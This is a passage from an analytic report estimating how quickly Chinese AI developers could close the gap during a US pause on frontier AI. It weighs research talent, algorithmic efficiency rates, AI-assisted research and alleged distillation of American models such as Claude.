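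A five-year pause beginning now would end in late 2031. The AI Futures Project expects China to be making its own chips in large numbers at about that time if enforcement is weak, and several years later if it is strong. The longer the pause, the more the catch-up time depends on controls over chipmaking equipment, which would have to tighten near the start of the pause to make much difference by the end.

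## Whether research talent would hold the holdout back

The evidence suggests that China already has enough people who can train frontier models, and that even a very large wave of departures from the United States would shorten the catch-up time by little more than a month. If China did have a shortage, a US pause might ease it faster than China could ease a chip shortage, because a researcher can change jobs in weeks but a chip factory takes years to build.

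### How many researchers each country has

Most counts of top AI researchers are counts of authors at NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, which accepts roughly a quarter of the papers it receives. The usual method, from MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), treats the country of a researcher's first degree as their country of origin and separately records where they did graduate study and where they work. MacroPolo has since closed, but in March 2026 The Economist applied its method to the almost 4,000 authors on 600 randomly chosen papers from the 2025 conference.

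The table combines those results with earlier figures from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) and with a Carnegie China study reported in The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*. It gives a range where the studies disagree.

| Share of top researchers | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29% | Nearly half | Half |
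| Working in China | 11% | 27% to 28% | 37% to 41% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 42% to 46% | 32% to 34% |

China's lead in 2025 may not extend to the people who build frontier models. The Economist points out that Chinese academics often need conference papers to win promotion and that Chinese companies publish more openly, while much of America's best talent works in secretive labs. The United States was also still by far the most popular destination in 2022 for a narrower elite that MacroPolo counted, roughly the top 2%.

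The author lists on a developer's papers are better evidence. Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart's *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (2026), for the Hoover Institution, traces the 356 researchers credited on DeepSeek's seven main papers. It finds affiliations for 271 of them, 145 of whom had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* says DeepSeek's team was "entirely educated in China", which is too strong for the company as a whole. Eighty of the researchers have had an American affiliation, and they are the most cited in the group.

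The evidence on Moonshot's staff is anecdotal. Its founder, Yang Zhilin, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. In *Moonshot, Revisited*, aiunderheaven describes meeting a few employees, two of whom had also studied there.

A frontier developer doesn't need a huge research staff. A recruiter in ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) thinks about a dozen Chinese companies can still sustain heavy spending on pretraining. If each had as many researchers as DeepSeek has authors, they would employ about 4,000 people in total. The Economist's sample contains nearly 1,500 researchers at Chinese organisations and covers only about a ninth of the conference's papers. Many of these researchers are students or work on other kinds of AI, but China would not need most of them.

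### Experience that papers don't show

Researchers who publish conference papers may still be unable to keep a very large training run going. In a run on tens of thousands of chips, some hardware fails every day. Even when the hardware works, the model's errors can suddenly jump after weeks of steady improvement. Engineers then have to decide whether to carry on, return to an earlier saved copy or change the settings, and a bad decision can waste weeks of computing. They learn to handle these problems mostly on the job, and companies publish little about how to do it.

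China has people with this experience, and DeepSeek at least has kept them. Thirty-one researchers appear on all seven of its main papers. In 2025, Zegart and Johnston found 31 on all of the first five, so these are presumably the same people, and none had dropped out by April 2026.

Chinese researchers may not have worked at the scale of the largest American training runs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took 4 × 10^24 operations, a twenty-fifth of the 10^26 run in the earlier example, though newer Chinese models have probably used more. Experience with one kind of chip also transfers poorly to another, as DeepSeek found when it failed to train R2 on Huawei chips. That obstacle may be shrinking, since the consumer internet company Meituan says it trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese-made chips (Fortune, 2026).

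Missing know-how seems to delay developers by months rather than years. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small team of academics came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, using limited public information. A frontier language model is a much bigger project, but Chinese developers start with much more experience than that team had.

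Simon (2026), in a brief for the Quincy Institute, argues that skilled people give a country an advantage only when its institutions can turn their skills into knowledge and products. In China, the obstacle appears to be a lack of chips. Chan (2026), a Brookings fellow, told a congressional committee in April that Chinese developers were making genuine innovations and that a shortage of computing power was holding them back. One innovation Chan cited is DeepSeek's more efficient version of attention, the step in which a model relates each word to the others. Other Chinese developers have since adopted it.

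### Who stays and who goes home

China keeps far more of its graduates than it used to. The Economist found that roughly a third of NeurIPS authors with a Chinese first degree had stayed in China in 2019, compared with 68% in 2025. Among Chinese authors with a graduate degree from abroad, the share who had returned rose from 12% to 28%.

Chinese-origin researchers who already have careers in the United States mostly stay. Sheehan and Zhuang followed up 100 who were at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere. Their result is a much better guide than the Hoover Institution study to what staff at a paused American developer would do. The Hoover study found that 70% of DeepSeek's internationally mobile authors ended up in China, but it started from the papers of a Chinese company, so most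 of its subjects were always likely to be there.

Both kinds of study could give different results in a few years. *China AI Atlas* includes 164 Chinese-affiliated researchers who finished their doctorates in 2015 and 1,480 who finished in 2025. Recent graduates therefore dominate any snapshot, and many have not yet had to choose between staying abroad and going home.

The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that the Trump administration has made it harder for companies to hire foreign researchers. Last year Purdue also withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked about researchers' ties to China. Turning away students would take years to affect the staff of frontier developers, so it matters little for a short pause.

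China is making it harder for AI talent to leave. In May, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad. Since September 15, the government has been able to stop people from leaving if they break its rules on technology exports, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Later that month, officials extended the approval requirement to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Taiwanese site Newtalk.

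These limits keep know-how in China, but they may also discourage people from bringing it back. A researcher in California thinking of going home would have to consider that leaving again might require a permit. Bloomberg also reported, according to InternetUA's summary, that ambitious engineers in China may leave early in their careers, before the restrictions apply to them.

Moves between Chinese companies spread experience without changing how many researchers the country has. ChinaTechNews reports that nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's main model team in the past year, about 30 of them for Tencent. Other senior staff at the big companies have left for specialised startups or traditional industries. Beijing could presumably bring some of those people back if it set up a national project.

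### Where paused researchers would go

A pause would leave fewer American researchers idle than one might expect. Companies would still run their existing models, and would want to make them cheaper and build products on them. Safety work, which both Amodei and IFP want more of during a slowdown, would also need people. Pretraining specialists won't necessarily make good alignment researchers, but much of the daily work is similar because both jobs involve running experiments on large models.

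Some researchers would leave anyway. The Economist found that 15% (about 72) of the 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5, who include marketing and design staff, had a degree from a Chinese institution. If they left for China at the rate Sheehan and Zhuang found, about seven would go over six years.

The rate during a pause could be several times higher. Over those six years, the United States was the best place in the world to do frontier research, and a halt would remove that attraction while it lasted. Pay might not keep researchers there either. Epoch AI puts junior researchers' pay at about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, but ChinaTechNews says elite specialists in China now earn up to $2.8 million.

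In a six-month pause, though, most people would probably wait for the restart, since it takes months to move abroad and learn a new employer's systems. Researchers with no ties to China seem unlikely to move there. The Straits Times reports that, despite China's new visa and generous grants, there were 30 Chinese AI researchers in the United States in 2025 for every one who had moved the other way. Researchers without ties to China would be more likely to go to a third country outside the pause, which would be a problem for the pause but not directly help China catch up.

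A few departures could still matter, depending on who left. The ten who returned to China in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample included Yang Zhilin, whose company now makes the best Chinese models.

The American government's simplest option would be to keep researchers employed, for example by funding safety research at the paused companies. It could also let foreign researchers stay if they lost their jobs, since many hold visas tied to an employer. The 2022 chip controls already stop Americans from supporting advanced chipmaking in China without a licence, and a similar rule could cover frontier training. But that rule would not bind a Chinese citizen who had left the United States for good, and American courts would probably strike down a Chinese-style exit ban.

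The government could also make the loss of talent worse. In June, according to Fortune, American officials briefly disrupted some foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. If they did the same to foreign staff during a pause, they would drive out the people they most wanted to keep.

### If AI does the research

The supply of human researchers would matter much less if AI systems could do their work. A country's research capacity would then depend on how many copies of a good model it had the computing power to run.

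A simple way to bring people into Gan's square-root rule is to give research labour the same weight as computing power:

research speed = √(computing power × research labour)

With Parrack's 3.5-fold advantage in computing power and a staff of the same size and quality, a leading American developer is about 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese one. If AI does all the work and each side's AI workforce is proportional to its computing power, the American developer has 3.5 times as much computing power and labor and is 3.5 times as fast.

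Automation could also help the holdout. The leader built its newest model with help from older ones, but the holdout could use that newest model to repeat the work, for as long as it had access. The last row of the table shows the case where this help doubles what the holdout's researchers get done. All three rows are based on a six-month lag and no other input from the leader's work.

| Who does the research | Holdout's speed compared with the leader's before the pause | Catch-up time |
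|---|---|---|
| People on both sides | 0.53 | 11 months |
| AI on both sides | 0.29 | 21 months |
| People on both sides, with better AI help for the holdout | 0.76 | 8 months |

In April, Epoch AI judged that AI's contribution to AI research was "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", though it expected this to change within a few years. Most of this year's models have come out since then, and the benchmarks from August give conflicting evidence on whether progress has sped up.

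Benchmarks can't show whether AI has reduced the need for research talent, because progress could stay steady while AI did more of the work and each advance became harder to find. The job market is perhaps a better test. Chinese companies would be unlikely to pay $2.8 million a year for a specialist if a model could do the same work, so at least some research skills are still scarce.

The scarce skill may be judging which experiments to run, which researchers call taste. Developers spend most of their computing power on experiments, according to Epoch AI. If AI can write and run experiments but can't tell which are worth running, the speed of research will still depend on a few people with good taste. Chinese developers have some of those people, and Epoch credits DeepSeek's researchers with great taste.

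Catching up also takes less research judgement than leading, because the leader has already shown which ideas work. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers produced their own within months. A shortage of research judgement is therefore a better reason to expect the leader to pull ahead again after a pause than to expect the holdout to catch up slowly during one.

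### What talent does to the estimate

Under the same formula, the number of researchers matters little. The Economist's figures imply that about 11% of the world's top AI researchers work in the United States and have a Chinese first degree (35% of the 32% who work there). Another 37% already work in China. If everyone in that 11% moved to China, its research workforce would grow by 30% and its research would go 14% faster. The catch-up time in the first row of the table would fall from 11.2 months to 9.8. If only a tenth of them moved, it would fall by about five days.

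The formula treats researchers as interchangeable, so it could badly understate the effect of losing a few exceptional people. It also assumes that newcomers are useful from their first day, which overstates the effect of everyone else. Talent would have little net effect on the holdout's progress in a pause of up to a year, and would speed it up slightly in a longer one, when more people would have time to move and settle in.

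China's engineers could still slow it down by mishandling a training run larger than any they had done before. A three-month run that failed near the end would add about three months to the catch-up time, twice the time China would save if every Chinese-trained researcher in America returned to China.

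## How fast the holdout's own research would go

If American developers stopped today, Chinese developers could catch up without any new chips, provided their methods improved enough. How long this would take depends on how fast methods improve and how much of that improvement China could produce by itself.

### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is how little computing power a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. Suppose a model takes 10^26 operations to train today and efficiency improves sixfold in a year. An equally capable model will then take about 1.7 × 10^25 operations. A developer could instead use the full 10^26 and get a model that would take 6 × 10^26 operations to train with today's methods. Researchers call that larger number effective compute.

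Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes two ways to measure how quickly the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls. One is to pick a level of capability, find the AI models that reached it with less and less computing power, and draw a line through them. The other is to fit a statistical model that relates capability to computing power and time. Both lack data, since developers often keep secret how much computing power they used for training. Drawing a line through a handful of models has given results as implausible as a 30,000-fold improvement a year.

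*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024), which covers pretraining between 2012 and 2023, gives the standard early estimate of about threefold a year. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025), which measures capability on a combined scale like the ECI, puts the rate at about sixfold a year.

Estimates have since spread much further apart. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute in Berkeley, estimates 16-fold to 60-fold a year for models from 2023 to 2025. It measures how much less computing power later developers need to reach a level that somebody has already reached, which is what a holdout would be doing. But one reader objected in a comment that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drive the result. Their developers are widely thought to have used a lot of computing power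 to make up for poor methods, so almost any later model looks efficient beside them. The error ranges in Epoch AI's survey of the literature run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Its author's best guess is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. This is easier to believe because Anthropic campaigns for chip controls and so has little reason to play down the importance of computing power. Some of Kaplan's figures also show that the threefold estimate leaves out gains from training after pretraining. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of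 the ECI. The ten-point gain must have come almost entirely from later training.

### Closing a ninefold gap without new chips

Suppose that China, with its present methods, would need nine times the computing power it has to match the frozen American models. If its computing power stays the same and its methods improve at a steady rate, then

years to draw level = ln(gap) / ln(efficiency gain per year)

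At sixfold progress a year, closing a ninefold gap would take ln 9 / ln 6 years, or about 15 months. At threefold, it would take 24 months. Closing Parrack's 3.5-fold gap between single developers would take about 8 months at the faster rate and 14 months at the slower one.

| Efficiency gain per year | Ninefold gap | 3.5-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold, the low end of Epoch AI's guess | 38 months | 22 months |
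| 3-fold | 24 months | 14 months |
| 6-fold | 15 months | 8 months |
| 10-fold, Epoch AI's best guess | 11 months | 7 months |
| 50-fold, the high end | 7 months | 4 months |

The time needed to close the gap depends more on the rate of progress than on the size of the gap. Shrinking the gap from ninefold to 3.5-fold cuts the time by a little over 40%, while moving from one end of Epoch AI's interval for the rate to the other changes it almost sixfold. If China also had enough chips to double the size of its largest training run each year, the 15 months would fall to 11.

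A ninefold gap is probably too large an estimate, because it compares national stocks of chips, and a single training run needs only a small part of either. Another estimate comes from China's six-month lag. If methods improve sixfold a year, they improve about 2.4-fold in six months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says the largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year, which would add a further factor of 2.2. The gap in effective compute would then be 2.4-fold to 5.5-fold, with the low end more likely if recent progress has come from methods rather than bigger runs. With methods improving sixfold a year, China would close that gap in 6 to 11 months.

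Barnett (2026) concludes from the same arithmetic in *The Closing Window* that governments capping the size of training runs would probably have to restrict research as well if they wanted to hold AI back for more than a few months. A holdout's research would not be restricted, so cutting off its chips could slow its progress but would not stop it.

### Why the measured rates are too fast for one country

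These rates all describe the whole field, including the leader. If American companies produce most of the improvements and then stop, the rate falls, but the statistical estimates can't show by how much. An Epoch AI author admits that one of his own papers of this kind assumed all developers have equally good methods at any given time, which is plainly false. A critic, Parker Whitfill, argued that true growth could be up to nine times slower.

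Past gains do not show that Chinese research was closing the gap, because a new method that makes both sides six times as efficient leaves the ratio between them unchanged. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that some tests hide a continuing gap. On a test with a maximum score, a developer with a fixed budget eventually draws close to one whose budget keeps growing, because both end up near 100%. On a measure without a ceiling, such as how long a task a model can complete, the leader can stay ahead indefinitely. A full halt is different because only the holdout's effective compute keeps growing.

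Some gains also appear only in large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Epoch AI reports that the improvements in the study add up to more than 20,000-fold when extended to runs of 10^23 operations. Almost all of that comes from the Transformer and from a better balance between model size and amount of data. But the experiments stopped at about 10^18 operations, so the 20,000-fold figure is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude.

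China already uses both of those methods, but the next ones might also need larger training runs to work well. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to show how this could distort the measured rate of efficiency improvement. A company trains a model with 10^25 operations one year and a better one with 3 × 10^25 the next. Its old methods would have needed 10^26 to match the second model, so efficiency seems to have improved 3.3-fold. But when the company tries the new methods at the old scale, the gain is only 2.5-fold. A country whose runs could not grow would get the smaller gain each year, and would need 29 months instead of 22 to close a ninefold gap. Davidson suspects the real distortion is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, before their runs have grown much.

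Better data may be a more dependable source of gains for a country short of chips. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) paired the public training recipe from each year between 2019 and 2025 with the public data from each year. In runs of 10^19 operations, newer data improved efficiency 12-fold and newer recipes 3.7-fold. If these gains multiply, efficiency rose 44-fold over six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. That is well below the usual estimates, but the experiment was small and left out everything after pretraining. Cleaning and selecting data depends more on staff and money than on giant clusters. However, some of the most useful data is the output of stronger models, and China could not produce that data alone.

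### From chips to research speed

A country with a ninth of the computing power would not do research at a ninth of the speed. Many experiments can run side by side, but researchers often need the result of one before they can design the next, and a long training run can't start until they have settled on a design. With more chips they also work further down their list of ideas. A common way to write this is

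research speed = (computing power)^ε

Research speed scales with the number of chips raised to the power ε. If ε were 1, doubling the chips would double the speed. Gan's square-root rule sets ε at 1/2, and Parrack's figure of 1.9 times the speed from 3.5 times the chips implies almost the same value.

Suppose the leader's research effort produces the sixfold rate, and the holdout's efficiency grows more slowly in proportion to its research speed. With 3.5 times less computing power than the leader, the holdout would need 16 months to close a 3.5-fold gap, rather than the 8 estimated earlier. With nine times less, it would need 44 months to close a ninefold gap, rather than 15. Both estimates are probably too long, because Chinese developers produced part of the measured progress and would continue to do so.

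Little direct evidence supports the square root. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) lists the exponent as an assumption, and Parrack says only that the advantage "may amount to something like" 1.9-fold.

The record of Chinese developers suggests a lower exponent. Epoch AI reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu, combined. If research speed grows with the square root of computing power, a tenfold advantage makes research 3.2 times as fast, so a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power should fall about eight months further behind every year. China's lag has instead been fairly steady. Either computing power matters less for research than the square root implies, or these developers benefit greatly from the leader's work. The second must be at least part of the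 explanation, and a full halt would gradually remove that help.

Other evidence suggests a higher exponent. Testing a method that works only at large scale takes large experiments. Epoch AI points out that modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws (formulas that predict how much a model improves with more computing power) and reasoning models all came from Google and OpenAI. But those companies had more money as well as more chips, and could hire almost anyone, so chips alone can't explain their record.

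For a six-month lag and a 3.5-fold disadvantage, the square root gave a catch-up time of 11 months. An exponent of 0.3 would give about 9 months, and 0.7 would give 14. These results don't depend on the efficiency rate, so they are much less uncertain than those in the table. But they assume that the holdout learns nothing from the leader and that its stock of chips stays the same.

Growth in that stock would speed research up, but probably not by much. In Gan's model, a developer that halves the share of computing power it puts into research takes 22 months to make the progress that would otherwise take 18. The delay is short partly because the developer's stock of chips doubles every six months. If China relied on its own factories, it would add about a million H100-equivalents to a stock of four million in the first year. If research speed rises with the square root of computing power,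 China's research would be only 12% faster at the end of that year than at the start.

### Whether scarcity makes developers more efficient

DeepSeek's success led to the idea that chip shortages force researchers to find better methods. Epoch AI tested this idea by asking whether each way of saving computing power helps developers with few chips more than those with many. If a method helps both equally, a tenfold gap between them stays tenfold.

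A developer with little compute may have some advantage in research, because a failed run on a small model wastes less compute, so it can try riskier designs. DeepSeek developed MLA, which reduces the memory a model needs while generating text, and GRPO, which reduces the compute needed to train on graded tasks. But developers with more compute can test more ideas, offer higher pay, and get more out of methods that improve with scale. Epoch AI thinks they are more likely to innovate faster. It concludes that a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute probably can't make up the difference, even if it combines its own innovations with copying methods and training on the leader's outputs.

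That conclusion applies to keeping up with companies that are still advancing. During a full halt, the holdout doesn't have to be better than the leader at saving computing power, because any improvement it makes narrows the gap. Epoch AI's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that China would overtake the United States without a pause, but a much weaker reason to expect China to stay behind during one.

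### When AI does part of the research

The best evidence on how far AI speeds up research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had staff at Anthropic for 11 weeks. It estimates that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is also confident that the acceleration is not explained by faster growth in training compute (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

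Taken at face value, those numbers mean that AI help makes Anthropic's research about 1.7 times as fast. When METR included other developers' models, the total speed-up fell to 1.4, and applying the same 80% would put AI's contribution at about 1.3. Outsiders can't check the reasoning behind these figures, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts that the blogger nostalgebraist began in 2024, offers another explanation. OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. At that time, AI agents were still too weak to do much research. Anthropic may simply have got the same boost from reasoning training a year later. If so, AI help has had little effect so far, and a holdout could not expect much from it either.

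If METR is right, the holdout would get some of the benefit of AI help. Going from no help to the full amount would cut an 11-month catch-up time to between 6.5 and 8.5 months. The actual saving would be smaller because Chinese developers already use AI in their work and have fewer chips to run it on.

If AI can do all of the research, better AI would find better methods, which would in turn improve the AI, and this could continue even without new chips. Davidson explains that the outcome depends on a ratio, r, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. In the usual models, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and gradually fizzles out if it is below. Epoch AI says existing estimates fall on both sides of 1. If r is above 1, a chip shortage would hold China back far less once it had models that could fully automate research. The risk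 of a long pause therefore depends partly on how close the leader's best models are to full automation when the leader pauses, because a holdout that caught up would be about as close.

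## How much of the holdout's progress comes from the leader

The longer catch-up estimates are based on the assumption that Chinese models improve partly because American ones do, so a halt in the United States would slow China as well. This is why the AI Futures Project expects China to need about a year to close a lead of only four to eight months. It says much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. mtslive points out that some people who make the usual objection to a pause, that China would overtake America, also say China got this far by copying, which seems contradictory. Both claims could be true if copying has brought China close enough to close the remaining gap without new American work to copy, though perhaps more slowly.

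Nobody has measured what share of China's progress comes from American work. The available evidence covers the separate routes by which that work reaches China, and a pause would affect each route differently.

### Papers, products and people

American researchers could keep publishing papers during a pause, and might even publish more. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to spend a set share of their computing power on safety research and to publish nearly all the code and results. A company would then gain little by passing off capabilities research as safety research, because its competitors could read it, but so could Chinese developers. The project accepts that the United States would have less reason to publish all its AI research if it were pausing alone, and so limits the requirement to safety work.

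A product reveals less about how it works, but it shows what is possible. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after the first. For example, other reasoning models followed OpenAI's o1, and one of them, DeepSeek's R1, took about a tenth of o1's computing power, if Epoch AI's speculative estimate for o1 is right. During a pause, China would have no new American products to learn from, but it would keep whatever it had learned from the old ones.

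Even a developer that understood a new model on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train its own. MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that they cannot simply copy the leader's methods.

Few researchers leave American developers for Chinese ones, but those who do take unpublished knowledge with them. That knowledge normally goes out of date as the leader finds better methods, so it would stay current for longer in a full halt.

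### What distillation can pass on

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, is the route that gets the most attention. Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* explains that it matters most in supervised fine-tuning, a stage after pretraining in which a model learns to imitate good answers. A typical training set has about a million prompts. The most useful part of each answer is the stronger model's step-by-step reasoning, which developers get by working around the service's normal limits. Distillation probably helps most when a model is entering a new field where American models are far ahead, such as research-level physics.

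DeepSeek's R1 provides a fairly clean test, because its answers have been used to train several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Epoch AI reports these scores:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (easier mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
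| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student distilled from R1 has nearly as many active parameters (the weights a model uses for each piece of text) as R1, but it scores seven points lower on AIME and nine points lower on GPQA. On MATH, even the 7-billion-parameter student comes within five points of R1, so judging by MATH alone would make distillation look far more powerful than it is.

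Based on this and a few similar cases, Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation lets a developer reach a broad set of abilities with several times less computing power, but doubts that the saving is as much as tenfold. If "several" means three to five, and methods improve sixfold a year, distillation equals about 7 to 11 months of progress.

Lambert thinks distillation is becoming less important. Developers now get more of a model's ability from reinforcement learning, which trains it on graded tasks, and using the most expensive American models as graders would cost too much. The strongest model is often not the best teacher, and sometimes a smaller one works better. Researchers who publish their whole training recipe have struggled to switch to stronger teachers. This weakens the case that a halt would slow China, because Chinese developers could use one another's open-weight models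 as teachers during the halt.

### The allegations

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* says that Moonshot used hundreds of fraudulent accounts to hold more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude. The exchanges focused on agent tasks, coding, computer use and vision, and Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. According to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Anthropic has since accused operators linked to Alibaba of using more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, or about 640,000 a day.

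In September, three American security agencies made similar accusations against six Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies believe the companies have extracted billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) since 2024. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development strategy, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

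These volumes are large enough to be useful for distillation. Epoch AI says about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. If each exchange yielded 1,000 tokens, Moonshot would have collected 3.4 billion and Alibaba nearly 29 billion. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax could have collected 100 billion. But these figures cover only what the companies gathered, and a developer might discard most of it or use it in a small experiment. Lambert suspects this happened to some of the data Anthropic described, which seemed meant for reinforcement learning but contained very few samples.

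It is also hard to find a period without distillation for comparison. Just Security says that Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly connected to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data from OpenAI's service as early as 2024. Most of the measured history of China's lag therefore already includes any help from distillation.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

The most specific accusation concerns Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in mid-July. A week later, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3 (SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026)). China rejected the accusation and said its AI industry had progressed independently (The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026)).

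*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a reply from Randy Xian, who works at Moonshot. Xian wrote sarcastically that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable went public on July 1 and K3 on July 15. Other researchers complained that the White House had given no evidence, and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

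The real window was somewhat longer than 15 days, since Anthropic first released Fable 5 in June. But Lambert, who has no connection with Moonshot, also thinks Fable arrived too late to affect K3 much. Fine-tuning on a teacher model's answers comes early in a long process that includes a lot of reinforcement learning.

On the other side, McGuire told the Council on Foreign Relations that K3 often identifies itself as Claude and that its language resembles Fable's. Lambert says K3 calls itself Claude because models trained on another model's text also learn its typical phrases, including its name. Older Claude models could have supplied that text, and Anthropic says Moonshot was harvesting their output months earlier. K3 most likely learned a fair amount from earlier Claude models and little or nothing from Fable. The resemblance to Fable would be better evidence for Kratsios's claim if someone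 showed that K3 was closer to Fable than to earlier Claude models.

If Moonshot got a lot out of Fable within weeks, Chinese developers could learn most of what they can from existing American models very early in a pause. If Lambert is right that this takes much longer, they would still be learning from the newest American models well into the pause.

### What Chinese developers contribute

Chinese developers have also produced their own methods, such as DeepSeek's MLA and GRPO. mtslive, who takes the dependence on American models seriously, says several techniques pioneered in China have become central to the design of American models. Epoch AI likewise notes that knowledge flows both ways, especially when developers publish their models. A halt in the United States would cut off the American contribution to this exchange, but Chinese developers would still have one another's work.

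Moonshot released much of its own engineering with K3. *Kimi K3*, a set of research notes on the model, lists a 47-page technical report and six collections of freely usable code, including software for dividing a model among many chips and the isolated environments in which K3 practised agent tasks. The environments are evidence that Moonshot can do its own reinforcement learning, which is the part of training that a developer cannot get by copying a rival's answers.

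A developer can build a strong model without distillation. A comment on *Do your capabilities homework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how Microsoft trained MAI-Thinking-1 to roughly frontier level with no distillation and little AI-generated data. But Microsoft has far more chips than any Chinese developer, so its success is weak evidence of how fast a developer with few chips could do the same.

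### Attempts to put a number on it

The clearest figure comes from Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, in the Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies' podcast transcript *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*. He puts the American lead at six to nine months and says it could be about 18 months without distillation. By those figures, distillation shortens the lead by 9 to 12 months, close to the 7 to 11 months implied by Epoch AI's guess. The match is encouraging but weak evidence, since Chhabra gives no method and Anthropic wants the government to act against distillation. Sasha Baker, his counterpart at OpenAI, agrees that distillation gives Chinese developers "a leg up" but thinks they would have very capable models without it.

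Anthropic has said that a lead of 12 to 24 months might be possible if the United States stopped both distillation and China's use of restricted chips. That range includes Chhabra's 18 months, though his figure was for distillation alone. The independent researcher Gavin Leech has made a rough estimate of where K3's abilities came from, but mtslive, who reports it, does not know how confident Leech would be in it.

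Even if 18 months is right, it does not settle the catch-up time, which also depends on how fast China would move after a halt. Suppose China is 7.5 months behind today, the middle of Chhabra's range, and consider two ways in which the lag might have been 18 months:

- China has always been 18 months behind in its own research but has kept up with America's pace. Distillation moved it forward by 10.5 months once and has kept it there. After an American halt, it would still advance at the old American pace and catch up in 7.5 months.
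- China's own research is slower than America's, and without distillation the lag would grow from 7.5 to 18 months over the next two years. China would then cover 13.5 months of American progress in 24 months, or 56% of the American pace. After a halt, it would need just over 13 months to catch up.

The second case gives a little more than the AI Futures Project's estimate of a year, and the first gives no bonus at all. Chhabra's figure fits either. (Both cases leave out any further distillation after the halt, which would shorten the second.)

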